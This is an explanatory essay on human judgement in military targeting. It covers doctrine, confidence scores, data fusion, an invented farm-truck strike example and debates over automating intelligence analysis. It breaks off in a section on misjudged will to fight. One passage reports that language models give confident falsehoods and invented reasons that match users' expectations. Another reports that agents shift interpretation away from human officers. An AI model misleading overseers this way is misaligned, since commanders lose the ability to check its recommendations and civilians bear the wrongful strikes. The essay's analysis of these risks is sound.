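# Human Judgement in Intelligence Support to Targeting, and What Machines Can and Cannot Take Over

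## How intelligence supports targeting in ground operations

In intelligence support to targeting, analysts establish for a military commander what a possible target is, what it does for the enemy, where it is, and who and what surrounds it. After an attack, they assess what it achieved. They use photographs, radar, intercepted signals, patrol reports and informants, and work beside the officers who plan operations and control artillery and aircraft. Until the late 2010s, people did most of the interpreting. In 2017 the United States began Project Maven, a programme to apply image-recognition software to drone footage. Since 2023, armed forces have used software on a large scale to help select targets in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. What such software can take over from analysts, and where it misleads, depends on what their work involves.

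The fullest public descriptions are American. The US Army's *Army Targeting* (2023) defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the enemy and that a commander may consider attacking or otherwise acting against. Under this definition, a lorry becomes a target because of what it carries and for whom, which nobody can tell from a photograph of its roof. Manuals like this record what an army wants its staff to do, and are weaker evidence of what staff do when they are tired and have many reports to read. The Army acknowledges part of this gap between doctrine and practice, noting that its units' procedures are often informal and that they typically lack the people and equipment to develop targets to the full standard of a joint headquarters.

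### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the repeated process of choosing what to strike, finding it, striking it and assessing the result. Army doctrine divides it into four functions: decide, detect, deliver and assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides the same process into six phases for all the US services: setting the commander's objectives, developing targets, analysing the available weapons, assigning forces, executing the attack and assessing it. Both distinguish deliberate targeting, for targets that planners know about in time to include in the plan, from dynamic targeting, for targets identified too late to include. Developing a target may take weeks or months at a joint headquarters, but minutes or hours in a tactical unit.

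In the decide function, which the Army ranks as the most important of the four, intelligence staff study the terrain and the enemy before any sensor searches for a particular target. They define the area, work out how ground, weather and civilian life will affect each side, evaluate how enemy units fight, and set out the courses of action open to the enemy commander. From this they produce templates showing where an enemy unit of a given type would probably place its guns, radars and supplies on that ground. The staff then list high-value targets, which the enemy commander needs for success, and pick from them the high-payoff targets, whose loss would most help their own side's plan. Once their own commander approves the high-payoff list, it guides what drones, radars and patrols look for. A judgement about what the enemy wants therefore limits what the sensors will later have a chance to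 find.

In target development, analysts work out what each candidate target is, what it does, where it is and what surrounds it. They break an enemy system such as air defence into components and then into single objects, asking at each level which parts the rest depend on. The Army sorts targets into facilities, individuals, virtual entities, equipment and organisations. It treats mass-produced equipment such as tanks and trucks as part of whatever larger target they belong to, so an analyst who assigns a truck to the wrong unit has misidentified the target.

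The target then goes through two checks, vetting and validation. In vetting, intelligence officers review whether the evidence supports the target's identification, location and claimed importance. They also consider what damage an attack might do nearby and what intelligence they would lose by destroying the target. They leave legal questions to validation, in which the staff and their legal adviser ask whether the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that govern when troops may use force). A target nomination then proposes an attack on a particular object or person and includes the supporting intelligence.

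The staff set detection standards in advance for how accurate and how recent a sighting must be. A sighting that falls short remains a "suspected target" that someone must confirm before anyone fires. The thresholds depend on the weapon. In the Army's illustration, cannon artillery needs the location of an enemy battery to within 150 metres, while attack aircraft need it only to within one kilometre. Each type of target also has a dwell time, the period it normally stays in one place. Once that has passed, even an accurate report from a reliable source needs checking again.

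Positive identification comes at this point. In the Army's manual, the phrase means confirming that what a sensor has detected is one of the high-payoff targets, if necessary by sending another sensor to look. Rules of engagement usually use it more broadly to mean reasonable certainty, before a strike, that the object or person is a lawful military target. This broader meaning is at stake when an attack hits the wrong people, since an operator can match a vehicle to the target list without knowing who is inside.

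In the deliver function, planners match a weapon to the target and estimate the harm to civilians. The law of war forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and it requires attackers to take precautions, including verifying the target. Staff first check the no-strike list of protected places. *CJCSI 3160.01B* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2015) sets out separate procedures for identifying these places, verifying them and changing their status. Analysts then estimate the damage around the aim point. The course that qualifies them takes five days, with 18.5 hours of lectures and 12 hours of practical exercises, according to a Joint Chiefs of Staff syllabus (2026). An officer can learn the method in a week because it is a procedure, but it requires intelligence work to establish inputs such as how many people are in a farmhouse on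 a given morning.

Analysts carry out battle damage assessment after a strike. *Methodology for Combat Assessment* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2019) divides this work into three phases. In phase 1, analysts estimate the physical damage to the target. In phase 2, they estimate whether it can still do its job and how long repair would take. In phase 3, they assess what the attacks have done to the whole system, such as the enemy's air defences. These judgements can depend on knowledge that imagery doesn't provide. In one example from the instruction, imagery of a crater lets an analyst call a building's generator destroyed. If it was the only source of power, the building is functionally destroyed as well. If the analysts know of two backup generators but cannot locate them, they assume both are running and assess only light functional damage to the building, even though the imagery is the same.

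Enemies also fake or hide damage, and the Joint Chiefs tell analysts to allow for that. Where no imagery exists, a commander may accept an estimate based on the weapon's known reliability, but analysts must then label the result "possible".

### Grading sources and stating confidence

The reports that reach an analyst vary widely in reliability, and NATO armies commonly mark each with a letter and a number. The letter, A to F, grades the source on its past record. The number, 1 to 6, grades the information on how well it fits with other information. The grades are separate because an informant with a good record can pass on an unlikely rumour, and a stranger's tip can match a drone image. An F or a 6 means that nobody can judge the source or the information, rather than a low grade.

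Analysts also distinguish how likely something is from how confident they are in that judgement. An analyst may think it likely that a truck carries rockets but have low confidence in that view because it rests on one blurred image and a guess about enemy habits. For damage assessment, the Joint Chiefs of Staff define "confirmed" as at least 95 per cent confidence, "probable" as 50 to 94 per cent, and "possible" as below 50 per cent. "Probable" can therefore mean anything from even odds to near certainty, and a commander who reads only that word cannot tell where in that range the analyst's confidence lies.

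*The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, an article on international humanitarian law, describes a fair evaluation of the evidence, including the credibility of its sources, data and methods, as critical to a reasonable decision to attack. That standard is demanding compared with what a headquarters passes along. Under the US Army's procedures, analysts keep raw data and notes in work folders and hand over a finished package. The shortest form, the target report that the intelligence staff sends to the fire-support staff, has eleven compulsory items, including the sensor type, the times of acquisition and report, a description, the activity, the location with its margin of error, and the dwell time. None of the eleven records a source grade, a level of confidence or who lives nearby. Units can add these, and the fuller package should contain some of them, but the format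 does not require them.

The commander has usually made many of the targeting decisions before a target is reported. At brigade level, a working group of staff officers debates the targets, and a board chaired by the commander or a deputy approves the high-payoff target list, the standards for a valid sighting, the guidance on how to attack and the plan for the sensors. The commander has the final say on acceptable risk and can delegate approvals. When a target appears suddenly, the commander or a delegate therefore decides only whether to attack now, keep tracking or ask for another look, under rules set a day or two earlier.

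### Three kinds of software

AI decision-support systems analyse data and give people findings, rankings or recommendations, but leave the formal decision to them. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, lists in *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* the targeting tasks that such tools support in the Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that US forces use to combine intelligence feeds. These tasks range from identifying and tracking objects to proposing courses of action, estimating collateral damage and assessing strikes, so software is now used in every function of the targeting cycle. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) object to treating these tools as one thing, because a criticism of one type of system often does not apply to another. Image recognition, data fusion and language models go wrong in different ways.

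Developers train image-recognition software on thousands of images in which people have drawn boxes around objects and labelled them. They adjust the software until its answers match the labels. Given a new image, the software returns a box, a label and a confidence score for each object it detects. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the example of software that identifies an object as a missile based on how closely it resembles the objects labelled "missile" in its training data. That data can become obsolete when enemies change their camouflage or habits.

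The number is a confidence score, a rating the system assigns to its output, and it may not match how often that output is correct. To check, a tester would collect every detection with a score of about 0.8 and count the correct ones. If eight in ten are correct, the scores are well calibrated for those images, but detections with the same score may be correct much less often on images from another season or sensor. The ICRC also gives a hypothetical example in which software reports 85 per cent confidence that a vehicle is an enemy battle tank that poses a threat, and recommends long-range artillery. Resemblance to training images can support identifying the vehicle as a tank, but other evidence is needed to judge whose it is, whether it poses a threat and whether artillery is the right response. The reader cannot tell which of these judgements the 85 per cent covers.

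Data-fusion software combines reports from many sensors. Wood and colleagues describe Palantir's MetaConstellation, which takes in satellite images, radar, acoustic detectors, ships' identification signals and social media posts. Palantir says it can alert users when the data meet conditions they have set. Association, which means deciding whether signs such as a radio signal and a shape belong to the same object, needs particular care. A wrong association can make the picture less accurate even as it adds detail. Two reports that trace back to a single informant can also look like agreement between two sources.

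Suppliers offer language models to write briefings, draft reports and answer questions in plain English. Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, warns that a general-purpose model will not inherently interpret "destroy" in its doctrinal sense, which requires that the target cannot perform its main function for the rest of the mission. This is one example, and supplying the definition would probably fix it. Omissions in summaries are harder to fix. A summary has to leave things out, and an analyst's qualifications are easy to cut without making the text read any worse.

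### A vehicle under trees

In an invented example, a brigade is hunting the truck-mounted rocket launchers of an enemy battalion. Shortly before six on an autumn morning, a drone passes a farm, and image-recognition software labels a shape under a row of trees, sixty metres from the farmhouse, as a military truck, with a confidence score of 0.81. Other drones are busy, so 45 minutes pass before a second look.

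| Step | Observed | Inferred | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detection | A warm shape about nine metres long, partly under branches | A military truck | The training images resemble this farm in this season |
| Data fusion | A short radio transmission within two kilometres, twenty minutes before the detection | The truck belongs to the rocket battalion | The battalion still uses last week's frequency |
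| Target development | Tyre tracks from the road to the trees, and a tarpaulin over the truck | A launcher under the tarpaulin | The enemy hides launchers where the template predicts |
| Positive identification | Two people carrying long boxes from the barn to a truck | Soldiers loading rockets | It is the same truck as before |
| Estimate of civilian harm | An empty yard during six minutes of video, and no entry on the no-strike list | An empty farmhouse | This family left when most of the district did |
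| Nomination to the commander | Nothing new | A launcher is reloading at an abandoned farm | The reader knows which words rest on which evidence |

Each row of the table starts from the inference in the row before. By the time the two people appear with their boxes, the file already contains a launcher, so the boxes look like rockets. Yet a farmer and a neighbour loading crates of apples would fit every observation in the table. An analyst who has followed the district for months might know that the harvest is on and that several farms there use old surplus army trucks. In that case, the software correctly identified a military truck, but the truck belongs to a farmer. Context here means such knowledge from outside the file, and judgement means deciding whether the doubt is serious enough to hold up the strike.

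Waiting is risky because the truck, if it is a launcher, will soon move and may fire on the brigade within the hour. The commander can order artillery fire now, keep a drone overhead until the truck moves, or send a patrol if one is near enough. The most useful question for the staff is whether anybody has actually seen a rocket, and nobody has. After a strike, imagery of a burnt-out truck would justify "confirmed destroyed" in the first phase of damage assessment, whichever kind of truck it was. Analysts would begin to test the identification itself only in the second phase, when they ask whether the battalion's fire has slackened.

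### Why ground operations are harder

Aircraft and warships stand out against sky and water, come in a limited number of types, and often broadcast their identity or reveal it through their powerful radars. Crews still make fatal mistakes about them, as in 1988, when the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down. On land, the background is full of other objects. Barns, wrecks, tractors and warm rocks all show up on sensors, and trees and nets partly hide what lies beneath them. The US Army lists tunnels, cities, jungle and mountains as terrain that makes targets harder to track, and it expects that staff in large-scale ground combat will often lack continuous surveillance. Gaps like the 45 minutes at the farm are then ordinary, and someone has to make an assumption about what happened during them.

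Civilians and soldiers also drive the same trucks on the same roads, shelter in the same buildings and carry the same telephones. On the ground, it may be obvious what type of object an analyst is looking at but not how it is being used, whereas at sea or in the air the main problem is often identifying the type. Carrying a weapon does not prove that someone is a soldier either, since police officers carry them lawfully, and the ICRC lists police among the people whom biased software may put at greater risk.

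Targets also change quickly. An article in the Eunomia Journal lists time of appearance, dwell time and "identifiable time" among the basic characteristics of a target, and all three may be short for a vehicle that halts under trees. Brigade staffs normally plan targets 24 to 48 hours ahead, can shorten the cycle to between six and twelve hours, and often have to carry out the plans they write. Buildings stay in place, but their use can change. A barracks can become a clinic without looking any different from above, and a database entry that was correct when an analyst wrote it looks the same after the soldiers have moved out.

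## The theoretical case that judgement cannot be fully automated

Better record-keeping could fix the outdated barracks entry. Other obstacles to automating intelligence work may go deeper, and writers on the subject often confuse claims about practical, principled and moral limits, which need different evidence. A practical limit exists because present data, sensors or software fall short, so engineers may one day remove it. A principled limit would remain however good the machines became. A moral limit is a reason to leave a task with people even if machines could do it well. An army that mistakes a practical limit for a principled one will keep using methods that software has overtaken, while one that makes the opposite mistake will keep paying for a product that cannot work.

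### Cheap prediction and the value of judgement

Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Jon Lindsay, an international relations scholar and former US Navy intelligence officer, approach the question through economics. Their paper *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) treats machine learning as an inexpensive form of statistical prediction. By prediction they mean filling in missing information from available data, which includes recognising a truck in an image as well as forecasting where it will be tomorrow. Judgement means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. Their summary for The National Interest, *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, gives the example that software may predict rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth the bother of carrying an umbrella.

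Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Machine learning makes prediction cheaper, faster and often better.
2. When something becomes cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable, as cheap bread expands the market for butter.
3. Decision-makers use predictions together with data and judgement.
4. War tends to supply poor data and disputed aims.
5. Therefore, armies that rely on AI will need human judgement more than before, and machines will not simply replace people.

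This leaves room for a good deal of automation. In an earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) sort tasks by how much relevant data exists and how hard the judgement is.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgement** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

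Judgement is "defined" when someone can state beforehand which action to take in which circumstances, so that one human decision covers many cases. According to a 2022 press release from Georgia Tech, Lindsay's university, the mining company Rio Tinto's self-driving trucks meet both conditions for automation. The company has good maps and regular traffic, and people rarely need to step in unless a road closes or an obstacle appears. Some medical diagnoses lead straight to a standard treatment, but the right treatment for diabetes or depression varies with the patient, so a doctor has to decide each time.

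The truck under the trees shows how prediction and judgement combine. Let *p* be the probability that the truck is a rocket launcher, *B* the benefit of destroying a launcher, and *C* the harm of destroying a farmer's truck and killing whoever is beside it. On average, a strike does more good than harm when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*). If the commander thinks a wrongful strike is four times as bad as a successful one is good, *p* must exceed 0.8, and if the commander thinks it is nine times as bad, *p* must exceed 0.9. Better software can improve the estimate of *p*, but more imagery cannot determine the ratio of *C* to *B*. Real rules are stricter than this calculation, because positive identification requires reasonable certainty however large the benefit. Still, once a commander has set a threshold, software can apply it to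 every truck in the district.

That last possibility weakens the economic premise. In a theoretical model of prediction and judgement, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb find that the two are complements "as long as judgment is not too difficult". This makes sense because a better forecast of an outcome is of little use if nobody can say what the outcome is worth. They add that, in complex environments, the effect of better prediction on the importance of judgement depends a great deal on whether it makes automated decisions possible. In the 2022 article, as extracted on the trade website OODA Loop, Goldfarb and Lindsay themselves call the overall effect of cheap prediction on decision-making "indeterminate".

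Suppose, then, that a commander sets the threshold at 0.9 and leaves the rest to the software. Human judgement becomes more important because so much depends on that one decision. Yet people exercise less of it, since nobody considers any particular truck. Goldfarb and Lindsay recognise that defined judgement tends to concentrate decisions at the top of an organisation. But they expect most military situations to be too varied for it, so even junior staff will have more to decide. This is a forecast about how armies will behave, and an army short of time could act differently.

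Goldfarb and Lindsay also define "judgement" more narrowly than in ordinary use. Most people would say an analyst showed good judgement by suspecting that the boxes at the farm held apples. Under their definition this is prediction, because the analyst fills in a missing fact from other facts, and a machine with the right data could do the same. They do want people to notice when the data no longer fit the situation, but that too is a question of fact. Their argument is strongest on values, such as the ratio of *C* to *B*, and it does not cover much of an intelligence analyst's daily work.

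Their own table supports the same conclusion, since it lists targeting errors as a result of sparse data in tasks whose aims are already defined. A brigade with an approved list of high-payoff targets and a 45-minute gap in its video knows what it wants but lacks information. More drones might help it with that gap more than officers with better judgement would.

### Lindsay's restatement after the attack on Iran

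Lindsay returned to the argument in *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (Georgia Tech, March 2026), after the attack began. He cites a Washington Post report that US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That averages one target every 86 seconds, although many teams worked in parallel and had presumably prepared most of the targets beforehand. Planners used Claude, Anthropic's language model, within the Maven Smart System to sort information and help decide on targets and priorities.

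Lindsay attributes the pace to decades of trial and error in gathering intelligence, analysing targets and assessing bomb damage, and to the many people who keep the systems running. He thinks organisations explain the successes and failures of decision-support software better than the technology does. He suspects, for example, that lax Israeli rules of engagement did more than automation bias to cause excessive civilian deaths in Gaza. Rules of engagement are a human judgement made in advance, so the example fits the theory well, but it also shows that leaving judgement to humans does not guarantee restraint.

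The restatement makes a stronger claim than the original on one point. In the 2022 Georgia Tech release, Lindsay asked when armies would automate judgement, or whether some components of it could not be automated. By 2026, Lindsay was writing that people have preferences, values and commitments about real-world outcomes, and that AI systems "intrinsically do not". If true, this would limit automation in principle. The staffing of the Iran campaign cannot establish such a limit, because it shows only how many people today's systems need in practice.

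Even if Lindsay is right that machines lack commitments, software with no values of its own can still apply a commander's values when ranking targets. The commander needs that ranking to match the one he or she would have given with enough time, and testers can compare the two over many cases. A machine's lack of commitments bears more directly on who is accountable for the strike.

### Why war makes poor training data

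*AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) breaks the complaint about data into parts, which makes it easier to test. The paper was written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. It mainly covers decisions above the level of the single strike, such as coordinating units and generating targets for artillery, but most of its points apply at lower levels too.

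Software tends to fail when conditions differ from those in its training data. A model that has learned to spot flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston might not do well in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. Conditions can also change over time. In 2020, models that had successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail when the pandemic changed people's habits. Data from civilian life may not apply to war. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Prediction Machines*, a review of an economics book by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, warns that a careless developer could treat data on people driving Teslas as applying equally to soldiers driving tanks.

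A shortage of relevant examples is a separate problem, and a large database can hide it. A forecaster may have millions of news reports and social media posts, but the events to be predicted from them, such as uprisings, number in the hundreds at most. Enemies also conceal their rarest and most valuable weapons, which are the ones a commander most wants to find. Probasco and colleagues accept that developers can fill some gaps with simulated data. This works for missiles, tanks and ships, whose physics engineers understand and can test, but it works badly for social and political decisions, because nobody understands how they are made well enough to simulate them.

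The available data may be skewed. Some units have poor communications and report their positions late or wrongly, and one busy sensor can send so many reports that its area looks like the centre of the battle. The enemy also distorts the data on purpose. Lindsay notes that decoys often misled Igloo White, a computer system the United States used during the Vietnam War to gather intelligence data for directing air strikes on North Vietnamese supply lines.

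Probasco and colleagues conclude that where observations are too few, AI is less valuable than traditional intelligence analysis, which can draw on a richer understanding of the particular case. This is a persuasive description of many wartime problems, but it is mostly a practical argument against full automation, because an army can collect images of the right district in the right season, retrain its software and test it there before relying on it. It may not be able to do so quickly enough during a war, since a commander who must fight next week cannot use data that will arrive next year.

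Deception is harder to overcome with better engineering. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that if AI becomes good at solving a problem, a clever adversary will change the problem. Any record of past behaviour loses value once the enemy learns that the other side relies on it. Collecting more of it does not help, so the difficulty is a lasting feature of war. But enemies also try to deceive human analysts. Deception favours people only if they notice the change sooner than the software does, which needs to be measured.

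### What language models change

CSET's point about scarce data applies most directly to software that learns a task from examples of that task. Language models start with general knowledge from a vast body of text, so their output can be useful even for a situation that appears in no military dataset. If a current model were given the farm file and asked what else two people carrying long boxes in autumn might be doing, its answer would very probably include the harvest. Knowing context that somebody has written down, in a patrol report or a farming calendar, no longer gives the analyst an advantage over the machine.

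In 2023, Lindsay acknowledged in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that AI seemed to be mastering "consummately human pursuits" such as creative writing and software design. Language-model systems called *agents* go further by carrying out a task over many steps with little prompting. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) examines their use in data fusion, intelligence analysis and battle management. It describes how initiative and interpretation shift from the human user to the system, and argues that the features behind this shift let agents outperform ordinary AI in parts of the targeting process.

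The advantage people still have over a model is knowing context that nobody has recorded. A patrol might know that one family stayed when its neighbours fled, or that an informant hesitated before naming a farm. An analyst at a headquarters two hundred kilometres away usually doesn't, and reads the same reports as the model. This advantage therefore belongs to particular people who have watched a place for a long time, and an army loses it when it posts them elsewhere.

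Probasco and colleagues warn that language models produce confident-sounding falsehoods and can generate false reasons for a recommendation. These reasons tend to match the user's expectations rather than how the system reached its answer, and they make people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. This could worsen automation bias, on which *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) finds little behavioural research in military settings. CSET advises against giving a tool that summarises reports for a trained intelligence officer to a senior commander who lacks the background to spot a missing indicator or an invented fact.

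The advice is sensible, but it gets harder to follow as the tools improve. An officer needs knowledge from elsewhere to check a summary, and acquires it largely by reading the raw reports, which is the work the tool removes. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* concludes that the abilities of agents leave human judgement in those parts of the process with too little effect to serve its purpose. This is nearly the reverse of Goldfarb and Lindsay's forecast. Both sides expect people to stay in the headquarters, but they disagree about whether those people will have anything left to decide. The answer depends on how much independent evidence a headquarters lets its staff see.

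### What the enemy will do next

Some uncertainty would remain even with perfect sensors and unlimited data. Probasco and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin. An observer who tosses it many times can become almost certain that the chance of heads is 50 per cent, but still cannot predict the next toss. They compare a commander trying to predict the enemy's next move to a player guessing an opponent's choice in rock, paper, scissors. They quote a Russian statement that AI could help in "eliminating uncertainty in situation assessment", and consider this goal impossible in most real settings.

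Predicting an enemy is like playing rock, paper, scissors, because the opponent is also trying to guess. If a player chooses at random, with equal odds for each option, no method can beat them on average. But few people manage to be that random. They have habits, and so do armies, which must move fuel and ammunition along existing roads. Better analysis can therefore reduce some of the uncertainty about an enemy, but not all of it.

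How much of judgement resists automation is an empirical question, and experts may overestimate the amount. *Judging Judgment*, a reply to the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on political forecasting, reports that certain models have outperformed expert judgement on complex political events, in a published record of hundreds of real-time forecasts. Forecasting political events differs from predicting a battalion commander's intentions, but the tasks are similar enough to cast doubt on any general claim that models cannot predict human decisions.

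CSET infers from irreducible uncertainty that people must still exercise judgement on the battlefield. The inference is incomplete, because a general cannot predict a coin toss any better than a computer can, so this uncertainty alone gives no reason to prefer either. It does follow that someone or something has to decide how much risk to accept when no further information will come. The claim that a person should decide is about authority and responsibility, and it needs its own defence.

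In a headquarters, the coin example is a reason to be suspicious of any assessment that puts 98 per cent probability on one enemy intention, whether a person or a machine produced it, unless the enemy has very few options left. A system that reported even odds and was right about half the time might be harder to sell than one that reported high confidence, but it would serve the commander better.

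### Experience and the limits of rules

Another argument starts from how good soldiers decide. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) is about systems whose users, and often developers, cannot see how an input leads to an output. Wood and Rebera draw on Aristotle's account of practical wisdom, in which a person of good character and long experience sees what a situation calls for without working it out from rules. Their premises are that rules have exceptions, that recognising an exception takes more than applying a further rule, and that nobody can turn this ability into code. They conclude that people can reach judgements that AI systems cannot.

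One of Wood and Rebera's examples is the "naked soldier", philosophers' name for an enemy whom a marksman catches bathing or enjoying the sunshine. The law permits the shot, and a targeting system could correctly identify an enemy combatant, but the sight may make a person hesitate. They argue that something that matters can stop a person who was never told to look for it, while developers cannot train a system on every factor that might bear on a decision to kill. They take no position on whether killing the soldier would be right.

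The weak step in the argument is the inference that machines cannot exercise judgement because no one can write it down as rules. Wood and Rebera reason that if these capacities could be codified, someone would probably have built them into the systems already. But engineers turned to machine learning precisely for abilities they could not write down. Nobody has a complete set of rules for telling a truck from a barn in fog, yet image-recognition software learns the difference from examples. Wood and Rebera themselves explain that systems are opaque because they form part of their programs from data, without a person necessarily knowing what they have learned. So even if judgement doesn't follow rules, a machine might still be able to acquire it.

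A better version of the argument concerns the examples used to train a model. People who label photographs of trucks mostly agree, and someone can walk up to the vehicle and check, but experienced soldiers disagree about whether to shoot the bather, and no inspection will settle it. A model trained on their decisions would reproduce some mixture of their values, and an army would have to choose whose values to include, either openly or by leaving the choice to a contractor.

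Experience also improves judgement less reliably than the argument implies. People learn from experience when they find out whether they were right, and in targeting they often don't find out. If a strike burns out the farmer's truck and the file records a destroyed launcher, the analyst gains experience that reinforces the mistake. Intelligence agencies know that their analysts have biases. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) criticise the agencies for adopting remedies without good evidence that the remedies work, but remain optimistic that the agencies could do substantially better.

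Adding a person to a good model does not always improve the results. Collins's blog post *People should use their judgment … except they're often lousy at it* quotes a finding that experts did better when they could see a model's answer, but still worse than the model alone. The same passage suggests letting people override the algorithm and recording the results to see whether the overrides help. A business can do this with loans or sales, but an army would first need to know whom it had hit. Its record would therefore be incomplete, especially for strikes that nobody followed up.

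Wood and Rebera acknowledge that automation bias, confirmation bias and the way a question is framed can distort human judgement, and they would bar some officers from deciding about opaque systems at all. They also treat judgement as a finite resource that fatigue and stress use up and rest restores. In their example, a commander faces an enemy that is mobilising on several fronts. She can cope today but will be overwhelmed if another front opens. They would then let her hand some tasks to software, such as sorting surveillance data or launching interceptors at incoming missiles, to save her judgement for the rest. Otherwise, they think opaque systems should stay switched off by default.

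One proposed safeguard against needless delegation is an imagined meter of a person's energy, running from 100 to 0. Someone who delegates tasks should finish the day close to zero, and finishing well above it means they have delegated too much. This is an odd standard for a commander, who needs to keep some energy in reserve for unexpected events overnight. It also relies on tired people to judge their own fatigue.

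The idea that judgement is in limited supply is still sound, and it has a consequence the paper does not pursue. If an officer can weigh forty nominations properly in a day and software produces four hundred, the officer must give each a tenth of the attention, refuse most of them or let the machine approve some. A rule that requires only that a human approve each nomination allows the officer to rush through all four hundred.

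### What people should keep even if machines did it well

The truck under the trees involves several tasks, and different limits apply to them.

| Task | Main obstacle to automation | What would favour a person |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the truck | Practical: too few images of this terrain and season | A test in which people make fewer mistakes |
| Knowing what the boxes may hold | Practical: some local knowledge is unrecorded | An analyst who knows the district |
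| Foreseeing the enemy's next move | Partly principled: some uncertainty cannot be removed | Evidence of better forecasts, since the limit binds people too |
| Setting the acceptable risk to the farm | Moral: the answer depends on values and on who has authority | A reason why a responsible person should choose |
| Answering for the strike | Moral: a machine cannot bear blame or punishment | The need for someone to be accountable |

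On these arguments, machines could in principle answer any question of fact in the table that people can. The case for keeping people in the process permanently therefore rests on the moral questions in the table. Software could probably learn to guess what risk a given commander would accept, and might guess well. But any authority behind the guess would still come from the commander, because being able to predict a decision does not confer the authority to make it.

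Wood and Rebera argue that a system may be more reliable than a person at a task and still be less suitable overall, because it cannot take responsibility for the result. When a machine fills a human role, it replaces only the functional part, and the responsibility passes to other people. This argument is convincing, but it leaves open where in the process those people should be.

A commander can take responsibility for a strike without having examined the target. The US Navy's Close-in Weapons System, an automatic gun for defending ships, can fire without a human order. Probasco and colleagues note that crews enable this setting only under strict conditions and according to a well-known protocol. Whoever switches it on accepts responsibility for a whole class of engagements, much as the commander in Goldfarb and Lindsay's account defines a judgement once and applies it many times. This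 is tolerable because an incoming missile is hard to mistake for anything else and has no one aboard. A similar setting for attacking trucks in farmland would make the commander responsible for cases he or she could not have imagined, and accepting responsibility would become something of a formality.

Reserving a task for people on moral grounds can also lead to more deaths. If, to use invented numbers, people wrongly identified six trucks in every hundred and a machine three, an army that insisted on human identification would accept three extra wrongful attacks per hundred. It would owe the people in those trucks a better reason than tradition. The real comparison is hard to make, but someone who holds that responsibility matters more than accuracy should be willing to say how much more. *AI Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War* (2023) treats the possibility of fewer civilian casualties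 as a reason to consider such weapons, but warns that giving machines the wrong degree of authority raises the risk of breaking the moral rules of war.

The same sensitivity that leads someone to spare a bathing soldier can also lead to wrongful attacks. Wood and Rebera list anger among the things that impair judgement, and an officer who has just lost friends may mistake a harmless lorry for a threat. A machine would neither hold fire out of pity nor open fire out of revenge. Which matters more depends partly on how often each happens, so even the moral argument needs some evidence of how people behave.

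*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* argues that if ethical use of lethal force requires human judgement suited to the context, then armies cannot ethically use language-model agents in lethal settings, because the agents take over the interpretation that judgement depends on. Diplomats have called for human judgement over weapons, both in talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and at the international summits on responsible military AI. A government that endorses those calls and also buys agents for data fusion has to explain what its officers will still be able to judge. It could keep agents out of interpretation, or give officers the raw evidence and enough time to disagree, but either choice gives up some of the speed it bought the agents for.

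## The record of judging morale, intent and will to fight

The recent American record of judging the human dimensions of combat (morale, fear, cohesion, leadership, intent and deception) is mixed at best, which weakens the case for leaving interpretation to officers. In 2021, US officials expected the Afghan government's forces to hold off the Taliban for months, but those forces collapsed before the last American troops had left. In 2022, officials expected Russia to take Kyiv within days, but Ukraine held it. A brigade's intelligence staff faces the same problem on a smaller scale when it judges whether an enemy battalion will stand, counter-attack or slip away.

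### Why will to fight is hard to measure

RAND, a US research organisation, defines will to fight as the disposition and decision to fight, to keep fighting and to win. Marine Corps University's *The Will to Fight* adopts that wording but notes that no definition is universally accepted. Sensors can't detect a disposition, so analysts have to infer it from behaviour, and the same behaviour can have several causes. A company that abandons a village may be frightened, out of ammunition or drawing its pursuers into an ambush.

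The will to fight also changes during combat. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which assesses foreign armies for the Pentagon, lists fatigue, weather, access to food and water, time in combat and the loss of leaders among the factors that affect it. The list appears in *Ukraine's Will to Fight* (2023), a master's thesis from the US National Intelligence University. Most of these factors can't be observed before a war starts, so an analyst has to forecast how soldiers will react to experiences they haven't had yet.

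People also hide their state of mind. *U.S. intelligence agencies review what they got wrong on Russia's invasion* (Merchant and Lee, Associated Press, 2022) reports that Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy discounted American warnings until shortly before the war, partly to prevent panic and protect the economy. An observer in Washington could easily have mistaken this calm for a lack of readiness. CSET adds that behaviour varies between populations, so a pattern that holds in one army may not hold in another.

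### Afghanistan in 2021 and Ukraine in 2022

At a May hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2022), Senator Angus King recalled hearing "over and over" that the Afghan government would last six months or a year after US troops left. "It lasted minus 2 weeks," he said. President Ashraf Ghani had fled in secret, without telling the politicians who were negotiating a peaceful handover with the Taliban. A soldier who learns that the president has fled has little reason to stay at his post, and nobody could have predicted Ghani's flight by counting weapons.

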